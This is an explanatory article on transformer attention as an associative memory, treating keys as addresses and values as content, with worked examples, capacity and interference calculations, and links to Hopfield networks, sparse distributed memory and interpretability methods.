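# Keys as Addresses and Values as Content: Transformer Attention Read as an Associative Memory

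## How attention works and why it is described as a memory

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its central component, attention, lets the computation at one place in a text draw on information from other places. Attention compares a vector called the query, from the current place, with a vector called the key from each place it can read. It turns the comparisons into weights and returns a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values.

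Many researchers describe attention as an associative memory, which is a store that a user reads by presenting a cue similar to an item's address. An ordinary computer memory requires the number of a location instead. In attention, the keys are the addresses and the values are the content. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares this arrangement to a book with an index. Readers use the index to find a subject, and all the book's information about that subject is in the text.

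### From text to queries, keys and values

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" has twelve. The model gives each token an initial vector and then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the question mark to predict the next token, and it should assign a high probability to "Ann".

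The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, a name that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues prefer to the older "embedding" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial vector and everything earlier layers have written. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, a small network that works on each position separately.

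The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head has four matrices, all of which the model learns in training. From the residual stream vector $x$ at a position, three of them produce the query, the key and the value:

$$q = W_Q x, \qquad k = W_K x, \qquad v = W_V x.$$

These vectors are much shorter than $x$. In the 2017 transformer the stream had 512 dimensions, and each of the eight heads in a layer worked with 64. The attention score between a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$:

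$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The division keeps scores from becoming too large as $d_k$ grows. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave almost no gradient to learn from. A softmax then exponentiates every score and divides by the total, which yields positive attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head computes the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by its output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

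The unscaled score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, and the contribution from position $j$ is $\alpha_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, so the four matrices matter only through two products. Elhage and colleagues call $W_Q^\top W_K$ the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and $W_O W_V$ the OV circuit, which determines what it writes. They also show that the outputs of a layer's heads add. The 2017 design concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is equivalent to splitting that matrix into one block per head and summing the products.

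In a model that generates text, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this restriction, called a mask, by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. In the example, "pie" has not yet appeared when the model processes "Ann", so neither the key nor the value at "Ann" can depend on it. The first position where both words are available is the "pie" of the second clause. A head can use "pie" as the address and return "Ann" in a single step only if an earlier layer has already copied information about Ann to that position.

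### The cache, and the place of position

The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones. A model generating text therefore stores these keys and values in the KV cache and computes only one new query, key and value per head for each new token. It can discard the query after use. Many recent models reduce the size of the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values.

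The cache gives the memory description much of its appeal. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) treats each row of the key matrix as an address, the matching row of the value matrix as content, and the cache as a memory that grows by appending key-value pairs. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) make a related point in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* about prompts that state facts and then ask a question. When the model processes a question such as "Who loves pie?", the earlier facts can influence the answer only through the keys and values the model computed while reading them.

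Dot products don't depend on word order, so the model needs a separate signal of position. The 2017 transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's initial vector. Many current models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. If the query at position $m$ rotates by $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ by $n\theta$, their dot product depends on position only through the offset $m-n$. The older method puts position information in the residual stream from the start, so $W_V$ can extract it as easily as $W_K$ can. The rotary method applies position only to the matching of queries and keys and leaves the values unrotated, so in this respect the architecture itself treats addresses and content differently.

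### A two-item memory worked by hand

Suppose an earlier layer has done its copying, and a head at the end of the question can read two stored items. The first has the key $(1,0)$, which stands for jam, and a value vector that stands for Pete. The second has the key $(0,1)$, which stands for pie, and a value vector that stands for Ann. The query is $(1,3)$, which points mostly towards pie and slightly towards jam.

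Without the scaling factor, the dot products are 1 and 3. Their exponentials are about 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum, 22.80, gives weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. The head therefore returns 0.12 Pete + 0.88 Ann. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{2}$ first would make the weights more even, at about 0.20 and 0.80. The result is a blend of the two stored values, whereas a computer's memory would return just one of them. A longer query in the same direction would shift more of the weight to Ann.

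Now exchange the two keys and leave the values in place, or exchange the two values and leave the keys.

| Arrangement | Weight on item 1 | Weight on item 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 Pete + 0.88 Ann |
| Keys exchanged | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 Pete + 0.12 Ann |
| Values exchanged | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 Pete + 0.12 Ann |
| Both exchanged | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 Pete + 0.88 Ann |

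Either exchange alone turns the answer from Ann to Pete, and the two outputs are identical. Doing both restores the original. The reason is visible in the formula:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}.$$

The sums run over pairs, and their order makes no difference. All that matters is which key goes with which value. (With rotary encoding this holds for the keys after rotation, as they enter the dot product.)

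An experimenter who sees only the model's answer cannot tell whether two items' keys or their values were exchanged. The attention weights show the difference, because they move to the other item when the keys are exchanged and stay where they are when the values are. Another method is to insert a key or a value from a different text, which adds something new to the memory whose effect shows whether it served as an address or as content.

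### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary is older than the transformer. Since the 1950s, engineers have built content-addressable memory, hardware that searches its whole store for a given piece of data. Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, which Gershman and colleagues count among the earliest formal key-value memories, stored pairs of vectors in a single matrix and returned one member of a pair when given the other. In the fast weight programmers of the early 1990s, one network wrote products of two activation patterns into the weights of another. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) notes that these patterns are "today called keys and values". *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) used "key vector" for the cue that the reading network emits, which is now called the query, and the memory compared it with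 the same rows that it returned. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) gave each stored item one vector for matching and another for output. The system took a softmax over the inner products of the question's vector with the matching vectors and used the results to weight a sum of the output vectors, which is the attention formula in all but the scaling. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) called the two vectors key and value, and advised designing the key to match the question and the value to match the answer. Early in 2017, *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues) applied the split to a language model's memory of its own recent outputs. A few months later, Vaswani and colleagues, who cite the end-to-end memory networks, built the transformer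 architecture on queries, keys and values.

### How researchers gather evidence

An attention weight shows how strongly a head reads from a token, but not whether that reading affects the model's prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews why early studies were too quick to treat plots of these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and other researchers removed heavily attended tokens with little effect. Researchers can test whether a head matters by intervening, for instance by setting its output to zero. Even this test can mislead, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone changes almost nothing.

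An interchange intervention, or activation patching, is a more precise way to interfere. The researcher runs the model on two texts and replaces an internal vector in one run with its counterpart from the other. In the example, the second text might read "Pete loves jam, Eve loves pie." Suppose replacing the original value vectors at "pie" with those from this text changes the answer from Ann to Eve, but replacing the keys there changes nothing. Then the values, not the keys, carried the name to the answer.

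Qin and colleagues used this kind of swap in their "mosaic" experiments. One prompt stated that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol; another had the same structure with Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They replaced the vectors at the first "Beth", in every layer, with those from "Eve", and then asked the model about Eve's family. If the model had stored the relationship as a tag on the daughter ("has mother Daisy"), the tag should have moved with Eve. Instead, the model behaved as if Eve's mother were Alice and her daughter Carol, so the name had taken Beth's role in the family. The pattern held in all the models they tested that could do the underlying reasoning. Because the swap replaces residual stream vectors, it changes both the keys and the values at that position. It therefore provides evidence about how names attach to roles, but separating the effects of keys and values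 requires intervening on each separately.

A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, trained to predict some property from an internal vector. A researcher could collect the value vectors at "pie" from thousands of sentences of this form and train a probe to predict the person's name. High accuracy on new sentences would show that the vector contains the name in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also compute the name from information that only implies it.

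With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it. The decomposition is approximate, and the name is a hypothesis that still needs support from an intervention, such as removing the feature and watching the model's output.

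### Four claims under one description

People who call attention a memory, with keys as addresses and values as content, may be making any of four claims, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

By definition, attention computes a sum of values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. This holds even for a model with random weights, so we can't infer from it what training puts into the keys or values.

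For a single head and a given query, the attention formula implies that keys determine where the head reads and values determine what it gets. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. The separation is less clean over many layers of a normal run, because whatever a head writes enters the residual stream, from which later heads compute their queries and keys. A changed value in one layer can therefore change where heads read in the next.

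The causal claim therefore needs to be tested by experiment in whole models. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, swapped the keys, the values or both between pairs of factual and counterfactual prompts with the same number of tokens. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, swapping only the values made the model answer as if it had received the other prompt, which is what the causal claim predicts. Because the swap covers the values of an entire prompt, it cannot show which of them mattered.

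The stronger, representational claim is that keys hold only addresses and values hold only content. The architecture doesn't require this, since $W_K$ and $W_V$ are linear maps applied to the same vector, and training adjusts both only to predict text. The key at "pie" could contain Ann's name without any query using it. In that case, the representational claim would be false even though the causal claim still held.

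The older memory networks offer only weak support for the idea that keys hold only addresses and values hold only content. When Miller and colleagues had their system answer questions about films from Wikipedia text, using separate keys and values raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 76.2%. In one of their main designs, however, the key was a whole window of text and the value was the word at its centre, so the key also contained the answer. Daniluk and colleagues took a single output vector that served several purposes and split it into a key and a value. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 82.0 to 78.2, and adding a third vector used only to predict the next word lowered it to 75.8. On a test built from children's books, the split made little difference. These results suggest that two vectors often work better than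 one, but they do not establish that each vector holds only one kind of information.

The two-item memory is a counterexample to the location claim that a model's knowledge is stored in its values. Swapping the keys changes the answer to "Who loves pie?" from Ann to Pete, although both value vectors are unchanged. The fact that Ann loves pie is stored in the pairing of keys with values, so it cannot be recovered from the values alone unless the value that stands for Ann also encodes "pie".

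The claim is even weaker for knowledge that a model brings to every text, such as that jam contains fruit. The cache holds keys and values only for the current text, so lasting knowledge has to be in the weights. Some of the confusion comes from terminology, because researchers also describe feed-forward layers as key-value memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that, in this reading, the layer's first matrix detects patterns in the input and its second supplies a vector for each pattern detected. Those vectors are also called "values", but they are rows of a weight matrix and stay the same for every text once training ends.

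## Attention written as an associative memory, and how much it can hold

The simplest memory built from keys and values is a single matrix. To store a pair, multiply the value by the transposed key, which gives a matrix called their outer product, and add that matrix to the store. After $N$ pairs the store is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^\top,$$

and multiplying it by a query reads it:

$$S q = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \,(k_i \cdot q).$$

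The right-hand side is attention without the softmax. It weights each value by the dot product of its key with the query. Gershman and colleagues call this sum the dual form of the matrix memory. The two forms return the same vector, but the matrix stays the same size however many pairs it holds, while the sum requires keeping every key and value, as the KV cache does. Attention computed with the matrix form is called linear attention.

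### Interference between stored pairs

Suppose all keys have length 1 and the query equals the key of item $j$. The reading then splits into two parts:

$$S k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \,(k_i \cdot k_j).$$

The first part is the wanted value and the rest is interference. If the keys are all perpendicular, the interference is zero, but a space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions.

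Keys that point in random directions are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the values are also random and equally long, the $N-1$ unwanted terms point in unrelated directions and their squared lengths add up. Relative to the wanted value, the interference therefore has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{d}}.$$

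In a head with 64 dimensions, each wrong item typically contributes an eighth of its value. If the store holds 65 pairs, the 64 wrong items together produce interference of size $\sqrt{64}/8 = 1$, as large as the value the query was meant to retrieve.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, express the same result as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, the expected squared length of the interference divided by the squared length of the signal. For keys and values with independent standard Gaussian components, this ratio is about $N/d_k$. Its square root gives the relative size of the interference and agrees with the formula above. A linear memory thus needs roughly as many key dimensions as it has pairs to store.

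The delta rule can reduce the interference. It first reads what the store returns for the new key, then adds only the difference between that and the new value. If the keys have unit length, the store returns the new value exactly right after the update, although the update may disturb older pairs. No rule can store more than $d$ arbitrary pairs exactly, because the outputs for $d$ linearly independent keys determine the whole matrix.

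Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Variational Linear Attention*, tested linear attention in small two-layer transformers with 32 dimensions per head. The models read a list of key-value pairs, then had to give the value for each key in a shuffled order. With 24 pairs, linear attention answered 7.4% of the queries correctly. The formula for random keys predicts severe interference at this load, about 0.85 of the signal. But interference cannot fully explain the low score, because a model with a form of the delta rule scored only 1.0%. The linear model also passed its keys through a function that makes every coordinate positive, so their dot products could not average zero as those of random keys do.

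### What the exponential changes

Softmax attention replaces each dot product with its exponential and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If we keep the same 65 random keys and lengthen the query until its score with the right key is 10, each wrong score is 10 times a dot product of typical size 1/8, so typically about 1.25 above or below zero. A longer query doesn't help a linear memory, because the signal and the interference grow by the same factor.

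After exponentiation, the right item contributes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. For a wrong item, treat the score as Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2 = 100/64 \approx 1.56$. The exponential of such a variable has the expected value $e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 2.18$, so the weight on the right item is

$$\alpha \approx \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 64\, e^{0.78}} \approx \frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026 + 140} \approx 0.994.$$

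The calculation approximates the dot product of random unit vectors in 64 dimensions as Gaussian and replaces a sum of 64 exponentials with its expected value. The actual sum varies by about a quarter from one set of keys to another, but this changes the weight only in the third decimal place.

The result depends heavily on the matching score. The same calculation for other scores, still with 64 dimensions, gives:

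| Matching score | Typical size of a wrong score | Weight on the right item among 65 | Wrong items needed to halve the weight to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 120 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.994 | 10,000 |

Random keys are a favourable case. If the text contains one near-duplicate whose key scores 9 when the right key scores 10, the weight on the right item drops from 0.994 to about 0.73. A single similar key therefore reduces that weight far more than 64 unrelated ones do. Always returning the value whose key scores highest would avoid this blending. Gershman and colleagues point out that this rule is ideal when there is no noise, but that even a small disturbance can make it return a different item.

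Zhong and colleagues derive a general formula for any function $\kappa$ that compares a key with a query:

$$\text{SNR}^{-1} = N\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[\kappa(k_j, k_i)^2]}{\kappa(k_i, k_i)^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared weight of a wrong item and the denominator is the squared weight of the right one. The division in the softmax affects both equally, so it drops out. With $\kappa = \exp(k_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})$ and standard Gaussian keys, the result is approximately

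$$\text{SNR}^{-1} \approx \frac{N}{e^{2(\sqrt{d_k}-1)}}.$$

For $d_k = 64$, the denominator is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. With 65 pairs, the interference is about 0.7% as large as the signal, compared with 100% in a linear memory. These keys have a squared length of about 64, so their matching score is $64/8 = 8$, as in the third row of the table. The number of key dimensions needed now grows with the square of $\log N$ rather than with $N$. This assumes that the query equals the stored key exactly and that the other keys are independent of it.

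The exponential version is still an outer-product memory, but its addresses are much larger. The exponential of a dot product is a sum of powers,

$$e^{k \cdot q} = \sum_{m=0}^{\infty} \frac{(k \cdot q)^m}{m!},$$

and each power is itself a dot product between longer vectors, whose entries are products of $m$ coordinates of the key or the query. Softmax attention therefore corresponds to a linear memory whose keys have infinitely many coordinates. In their experiments, Zhong and colleagues found that limited numerical precision cuts the series off at around the seventh or eighth power. A matrix would still be impractical, since a key with 64 coordinates has about four trillion ordered products of seven coordinates. The model instead keeps the original keys and values and computes the exponentials afresh for each query. It avoids most of the interference at the price of a cache that grows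 with the text.

### The equivalence with modern Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, stores patterns and restores them from damaged copies. It starts from the damaged copy and updates its state until the state stops changing. This kind of memory is autoassociative, meaning a stored pattern serves as both key and value, whereas a heteroassociative memory returns something other than the key. A classical Hopfield network with $d$ binary units can hold about $0.138d$ random patterns if small errors are acceptable, which is about nine for 64 units.

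Later versions replaced the quadratic function in the original design with steeper ones and gained capacity. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version from binary to continuous vectors. If the columns of a matrix $X$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the current state, their update is

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\, \text{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi),$$

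where the positive number $\beta$ sets how sharply the network selects. The update lowers an energy function,

$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_i e^{\beta x_i \cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\, \xi \cdot \xi + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is low when the state aligns with a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a stationary value of this energy.

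They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with $d$. The theorem requires patterns of equal length, and it counts a pattern as stored only if every starting state in a region around it converges to one fixed point in that region. With a failure probability of 0.001, their formula guarantees about 7 patterns in one example with 20 dimensions and about 11 in another with 75. These are lower bounds, so the true capacity may be much larger, but exponential growth in the bound does not guarantee that a small head can hold thousands of items.

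Another theorem shows that if the query starts close enough to a pattern, the retrieval error after one update shrinks exponentially as the pattern's separation grows. Separation is the pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. When several patterns are similar to each other but far from the rest, the state can settle near their average. When no pattern is well separated, the state settles near the average of all of them. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the early layers of trained transformers mostly average over everything, while those in higher layers average over subsets, so many heads do not look up a single item.

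Ramsauer and colleagues obtain attention from this update by using the head's keys as patterns and its query as the state, setting $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, and multiplying the result by another matrix. The update returns a mixture of keys, so each value produced this way is a linear function of its key. They then replace the combined matrix with an independent $W_V$, as in a transformer. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) equates the update with single-head attention under a narrower condition, that the projections are identity matrices.

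The independent $W_V$ matters for reading keys as addresses and values as content, because a linear map can compute the value from the key only if the key keeps everything the value needs. In the 2017 transformer, the key and value projections each reduce 512 dimensions to 64, and nothing forces them to keep the same information. The strict Hopfield equivalence describes a head whose keys contain all of its content, so it cannot support the claim that keys hold only addresses.

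The proof that energy always falls also does not cover separate keys and values. Masumura and Taki (2025) note in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* that using unrelated matrices for matching and output violates the assumption behind the proof. A trained head also performs only one retrieval step. Its output joins the residual stream, which other components also change, and the next layer applies different matrices to the result. The one-step theorem makes this difference smaller for well-separated keys, but not for similar ones. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ is fixed, but training determines the lengths of the queries and keys, so each head learns its own effective $\beta$.

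Masumura and Taki based a new design on one of the differences between attention and Hopfield networks. In the more general Hopfield network, one set of units holds the state and another holds the match with each memory. Ordinary attention results if the matching units respond instantly and the update has a particular step size. Masumura and Taki let the matching units respond gradually, so their transformer carries a running average of attention scores from layer to layer. When they trained a small GPT-2 model (an early OpenAI language model) from scratch on Wikipedia text, the change lowered perplexity from 22.87 to 20.70. With Llama, a more recent architecture, the improvement was much smaller, from 14.49 to 14.29. Hopfield theory can thus lead to useful changes to attention, even though a standard head lacks most of the dynamics it describes.

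### The approximation to sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, from 1988, can keep address and content separate, so it matches keys and values more closely. Its addresses are binary strings, and many storage units sit at random addresses. To write a pattern, the memory adds the pattern's content to every unit whose address differs from the pattern's address in at most $r$ digits. To read, it sums the contents of all units within $r$ digits of the query and takes a majority vote for each digit of the output.

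Each stored pattern is therefore weighted in proportion to its overlap with the query, meaning the number of units that the pattern was written to and the query also reads. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, show that for nearby patterns this overlap shrinks almost exponentially as the query moves away from the pattern's address. Replacing the overlap with an exact exponential makes the weights in the average a softmax.

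The approximation mainly requires that queries and keys have unit length, so that their dot product depends only on the angle between them, and that the scale $\beta$ fits the chosen radius $r$. Even then, Kanerva's memory gives no weight to a pattern more than $2r$ from the query, because their neighbourhoods no longer overlap, whereas softmax weights never reach zero. Kanerva's memory also spreads each pattern over many shared units, while attention keeps a separate key and value for each token.

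Bricken and Pehlevan compared the theory with trained models. For 64-digit addresses and up to 1,024 random patterns, they calculated that a radius of 5 allows the most patterns, 11 gives the clearest retrieval and 15 tolerates the most noise in the query. Each radius corresponds to a value of $\beta$. Some transformers normalise queries and keys and learn $\beta$ explicitly. In translation models of this kind, the learned values ranged from 10 to 25, which fall among the values that are optimal under the theory.

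Ordinary GPT-2 does not normalise its queries and keys, so Bricken and Pehlevan had to infer $\beta$. They ran eight texts through a small and a large version of the model and took the highest scaled score in each head as its effective $\beta$. These values ranged from 3 to 71, with almost all between 3 and 12. The researchers regard them as lower bounds, because eight texts may not produce the highest score a head can reach.

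This check covers only the scale, and it is weak evidence even for that. Adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so the highest score alone doesn't determine how sharply a head selects. The range also isn't specific to Kanerva's memory, since any head that has to pick one item out of hundreds with random keys needs a matching score of roughly 5 to 10, as the table above shows. GPT-2's scores, pooled over all heads and texts, were roughly normally distributed around a point close to zero, which gives some support to the Gaussian approximation. But Bricken and Pehlevan also found that some values with very little attention were much longer than the others and could dominate the sum, so a weight of 0.994 guarantees a clean reading only if the values have similar lengths.

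### Why two vectors can be better than one

A memory with a single vector per item must use that vector both to find the item and to return its content. The vectors should be easy to tell apart so that the memory finds the right item, but they should also represent the content faithfully, which makes the vectors for similar items similar. Gershman and colleagues argue that separate keys and values remove this conflict, because training can optimise the keys for discrimination and the values for fidelity. They propose that the brain divides the work similarly, with keys in the hippocampus and values in the neocortex, though they describe this connection as speculative.

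A small simulation illustrates the argument. Its memory consists of pairs of two-dimensional keys and values that start at random positions and can move freely during training. Each pair belongs to a class, and each class has a target vector, such as $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. Given one of its own keys as a query, the memory should return the target for that key's class. With two classes, training pushed the keys into opposite quadrants, where the softmax can easily separate them, and moved the values to represent the targets. Training with three classes gave a similar result.

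The simulation shows that the best arrangement for keys can differ from the best arrangement for values, but the trained keys still carry information about the content. They form one group per class, so a key is enough to identify its class and therefore the target the memory should return. The simulation leaves out a constraint on transformers, where keys and values are both projections of the same residual stream.

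In a second simulation, on forgetting, Gershman and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and then T-shirts from trousers in pictures. Accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. Gradient descent builds a weight matrix by adding outer products of inputs and error signals, so the trained network is a kind of key-value memory (a later section covers this reading of weights). When the researchers multiplied the keys from the digit training by a number greater than 1, the network could classify digits again without retraining. The old pairs were still present, but newer ones had outweighed them. The result supports the view that forgetting can be a failure of retrieval. It cannot show whether the keys or the values were responsible, because multiplying the values instead has exactly the same effect in this network.

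### How many relations the query and key matrices can support

The calculations so far assume that the query already points towards the right key. In a transformer, the weights must produce this alignment. If a head should attend from each country to its capital, for example, its query and key matrices must encode all of those pairings. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how large the matrices must be.

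Adler represents the relations as a directed graph with $m$ items and $m'$ edges. Given any selection of the items as context, the attention layer must identify, for each item, which others in the context it has an edge to. The measure of size is the total key dimension $D_K$, which is the number of heads times the key dimension of each. For a residual stream of width $d_{\text{model}}$, Adler proves that $D_K$ must grow at least in proportion to

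$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}.$$

A counting argument makes the form of this bound plausible. Specifying which $m'$ of the $m^2$ possible edges are present takes roughly $m' \log(m^2/m')$ bits, and the number of entries in the query and key matrices available to encode those bits is proportional to $d_{\text{model}} D_K$. Doubling the number of edges therefore requires about twice the total key dimension.

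Adler also constructs weights that come close to the bound. In the simplest case, every item has its own dimension in the residual stream and exactly one target. Each item's key is a random string of $d_k$ plus and minus ones, and its query is its target's key. The matching score is $d_k$, while the others are around $\sqrt{d_k}$, so a key dimension proportional to $\log m$ is enough to separate all of them. The outer-product memory has the same contrast between signal and interference.

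A real residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are items to represent, so the items' vectors overlap. Each relation a head encodes therefore adds noise to the others, and Adler shows that dividing the same total key dimension, $D_K$, among many small heads reduces this noise. Several heads help even when each item has a single target, so the advantage does not depend on attending to several places at once. In Adler's experiments, performance rose sharply once $D_K$ reached about the predicted size. The advantage of several heads persisted in a single transformer layer trained on fixed GPT-2 embeddings.

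Zhong and colleagues saw a related effect in a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small. Merging all the heads of a layer into one wide head improved linear attention, which needs the extra key dimensions to limit interference, but made softmax attention worse. Zhong and colleagues measure capacity by the number of items that compete within a text, whereas Adler measures it by the number of relations that the weights can encode. A head could have enough dimensions to separate thousands of random keys in the cache and still lack the weights to form the right query for each.

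### The freedom of basis

The attention weights depend on queries and keys only through their dot products, so different sets of vectors can produce exactly the same behaviour. Take any invertible matrix $A$, multiply every query by $A$ and every key by the inverse of its transpose:

$$q' = A q, \qquad k' = A^{-\top} k.$$

The scores do not change, because

$$q' \cdot k' = q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} k = q \cdot k.$$

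A model can absorb the change into its weights by replacing $W_Q$ with $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $A^{-\top} W_K$. This leaves the QK circuit $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the head's behavior the same.

The two-item memory from the previous section had the keys $(1,0)$ for jam and $(0,1)$ for pie, and the query $(1,3)$. Choose

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query becomes $(4,3)$ and the keys become $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. The scores are still 1 and 3, so the head returns the same mixture of Pete and Ann. But the keys are no longer perpendicular, and the second coordinate no longer stands for pie alone. The angle between two keys, the length of a key and the meaning of a coordinate all depend on the choice of basis, which makes any claim about a single coordinate of a key problematic. If a model normalises its queries and keys to unit length, as in the translation models above,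 a general $A$ would change the lengths and therefore the scores, and only rotations and reflections would leave the scores unchanged.

Rotary position encoding restricts the freedom in a different way. If $R_s$ is the rotation for an offset of $s$ tokens, the score is $q^\top R_s k$. After the change of basis it becomes

$$q^\top A^\top R_s A^{-\top} k,$$

which equals the original for every query and key only if $A$ commutes with all the rotations, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own rate, so $A$ cannot mix different pairs. Within a pair, it can only rotate both query and key by the same angle and scale them by inverse factors. That leaves two free numbers per pair. A head with 64 dimensions has 64 free numbers in total, compared with $64^2 = 4{,}096$ without rotary encoding. The pairs themselves therefore have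 a fixed meaning in a rotary model, as each corresponds to a particular rate of rotation, but the two axes within a pair do not.

Values have a similar freedom with respect to the output matrix. Multiply every value by an invertible matrix $B$ and replace $W_O$ by $W_O B^{-1}$. Since the head only takes a weighted sum of the values before applying $W_O$, the two changes cancel:

$$W_O B^{-1} \sum_j \alpha_{ij} B v_j = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

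Rotary encoding is not applied to the values, so $B$ can be any invertible matrix. When several heads share one set of keys and values, they must also share $A$ and $B$, and each head's query and output matrices must change to match.

### From the equation to trained heads

The memory equation holds for any weights, so it fits very different heads equally well. In a head with $W_K = W_V$, every key is identical to its value, so the address contains all of the content. In another head, the keys might encode only each token's position and the values only its identity.

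The capacity results assume that the keys have certain properties, such as random directions or good separation, and establish what a head could store if they did. They therefore do not show which of these two a trained head resembles. Using learning theory, Kawata and Suzuki (2026) prove in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* that a shallow softmax transformer fitted to enough examples learns to pick out the relevant part of a context and predict from it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the vectors identifying the parts are at least 90 degrees apart and that there are no more of them than dimensions. Fitting data can therefore produce associative recall in a suitable setting, but the proof does not establish what keys and values a language model learns from ordinary text.

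## What keys encode: how a head chooses where to read

A key affects a model's output only through its dot products with queries. Researchers therefore study what trained keys encode by decomposing attention scores and identifying the properties that raise or lower them. This method reveals the part of a key that serves as an address, but not any other information the key contains.

### The score as a sum over pairs of features

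The unscaled score $s = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k$ is bilinear in $x_q$ and $x_k$, the residual stream vectors at the reading and source positions, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. So if each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum with one term for every pairing of a part of $x_q$ with a part of $x_k$.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this property to explain where heads attend in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of each layer, which gives

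$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j d_j + b + e_k.$$

The vectors $d_i$ are feature directions, $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the features' activations at the two positions, $b$ is a constant bias, and $e_q$ and $e_k$ are the errors of the reconstruction. Multiplying out yields

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j \; d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with } b \;+\; \text{terms with } e_q \text{ or } e_k.$$

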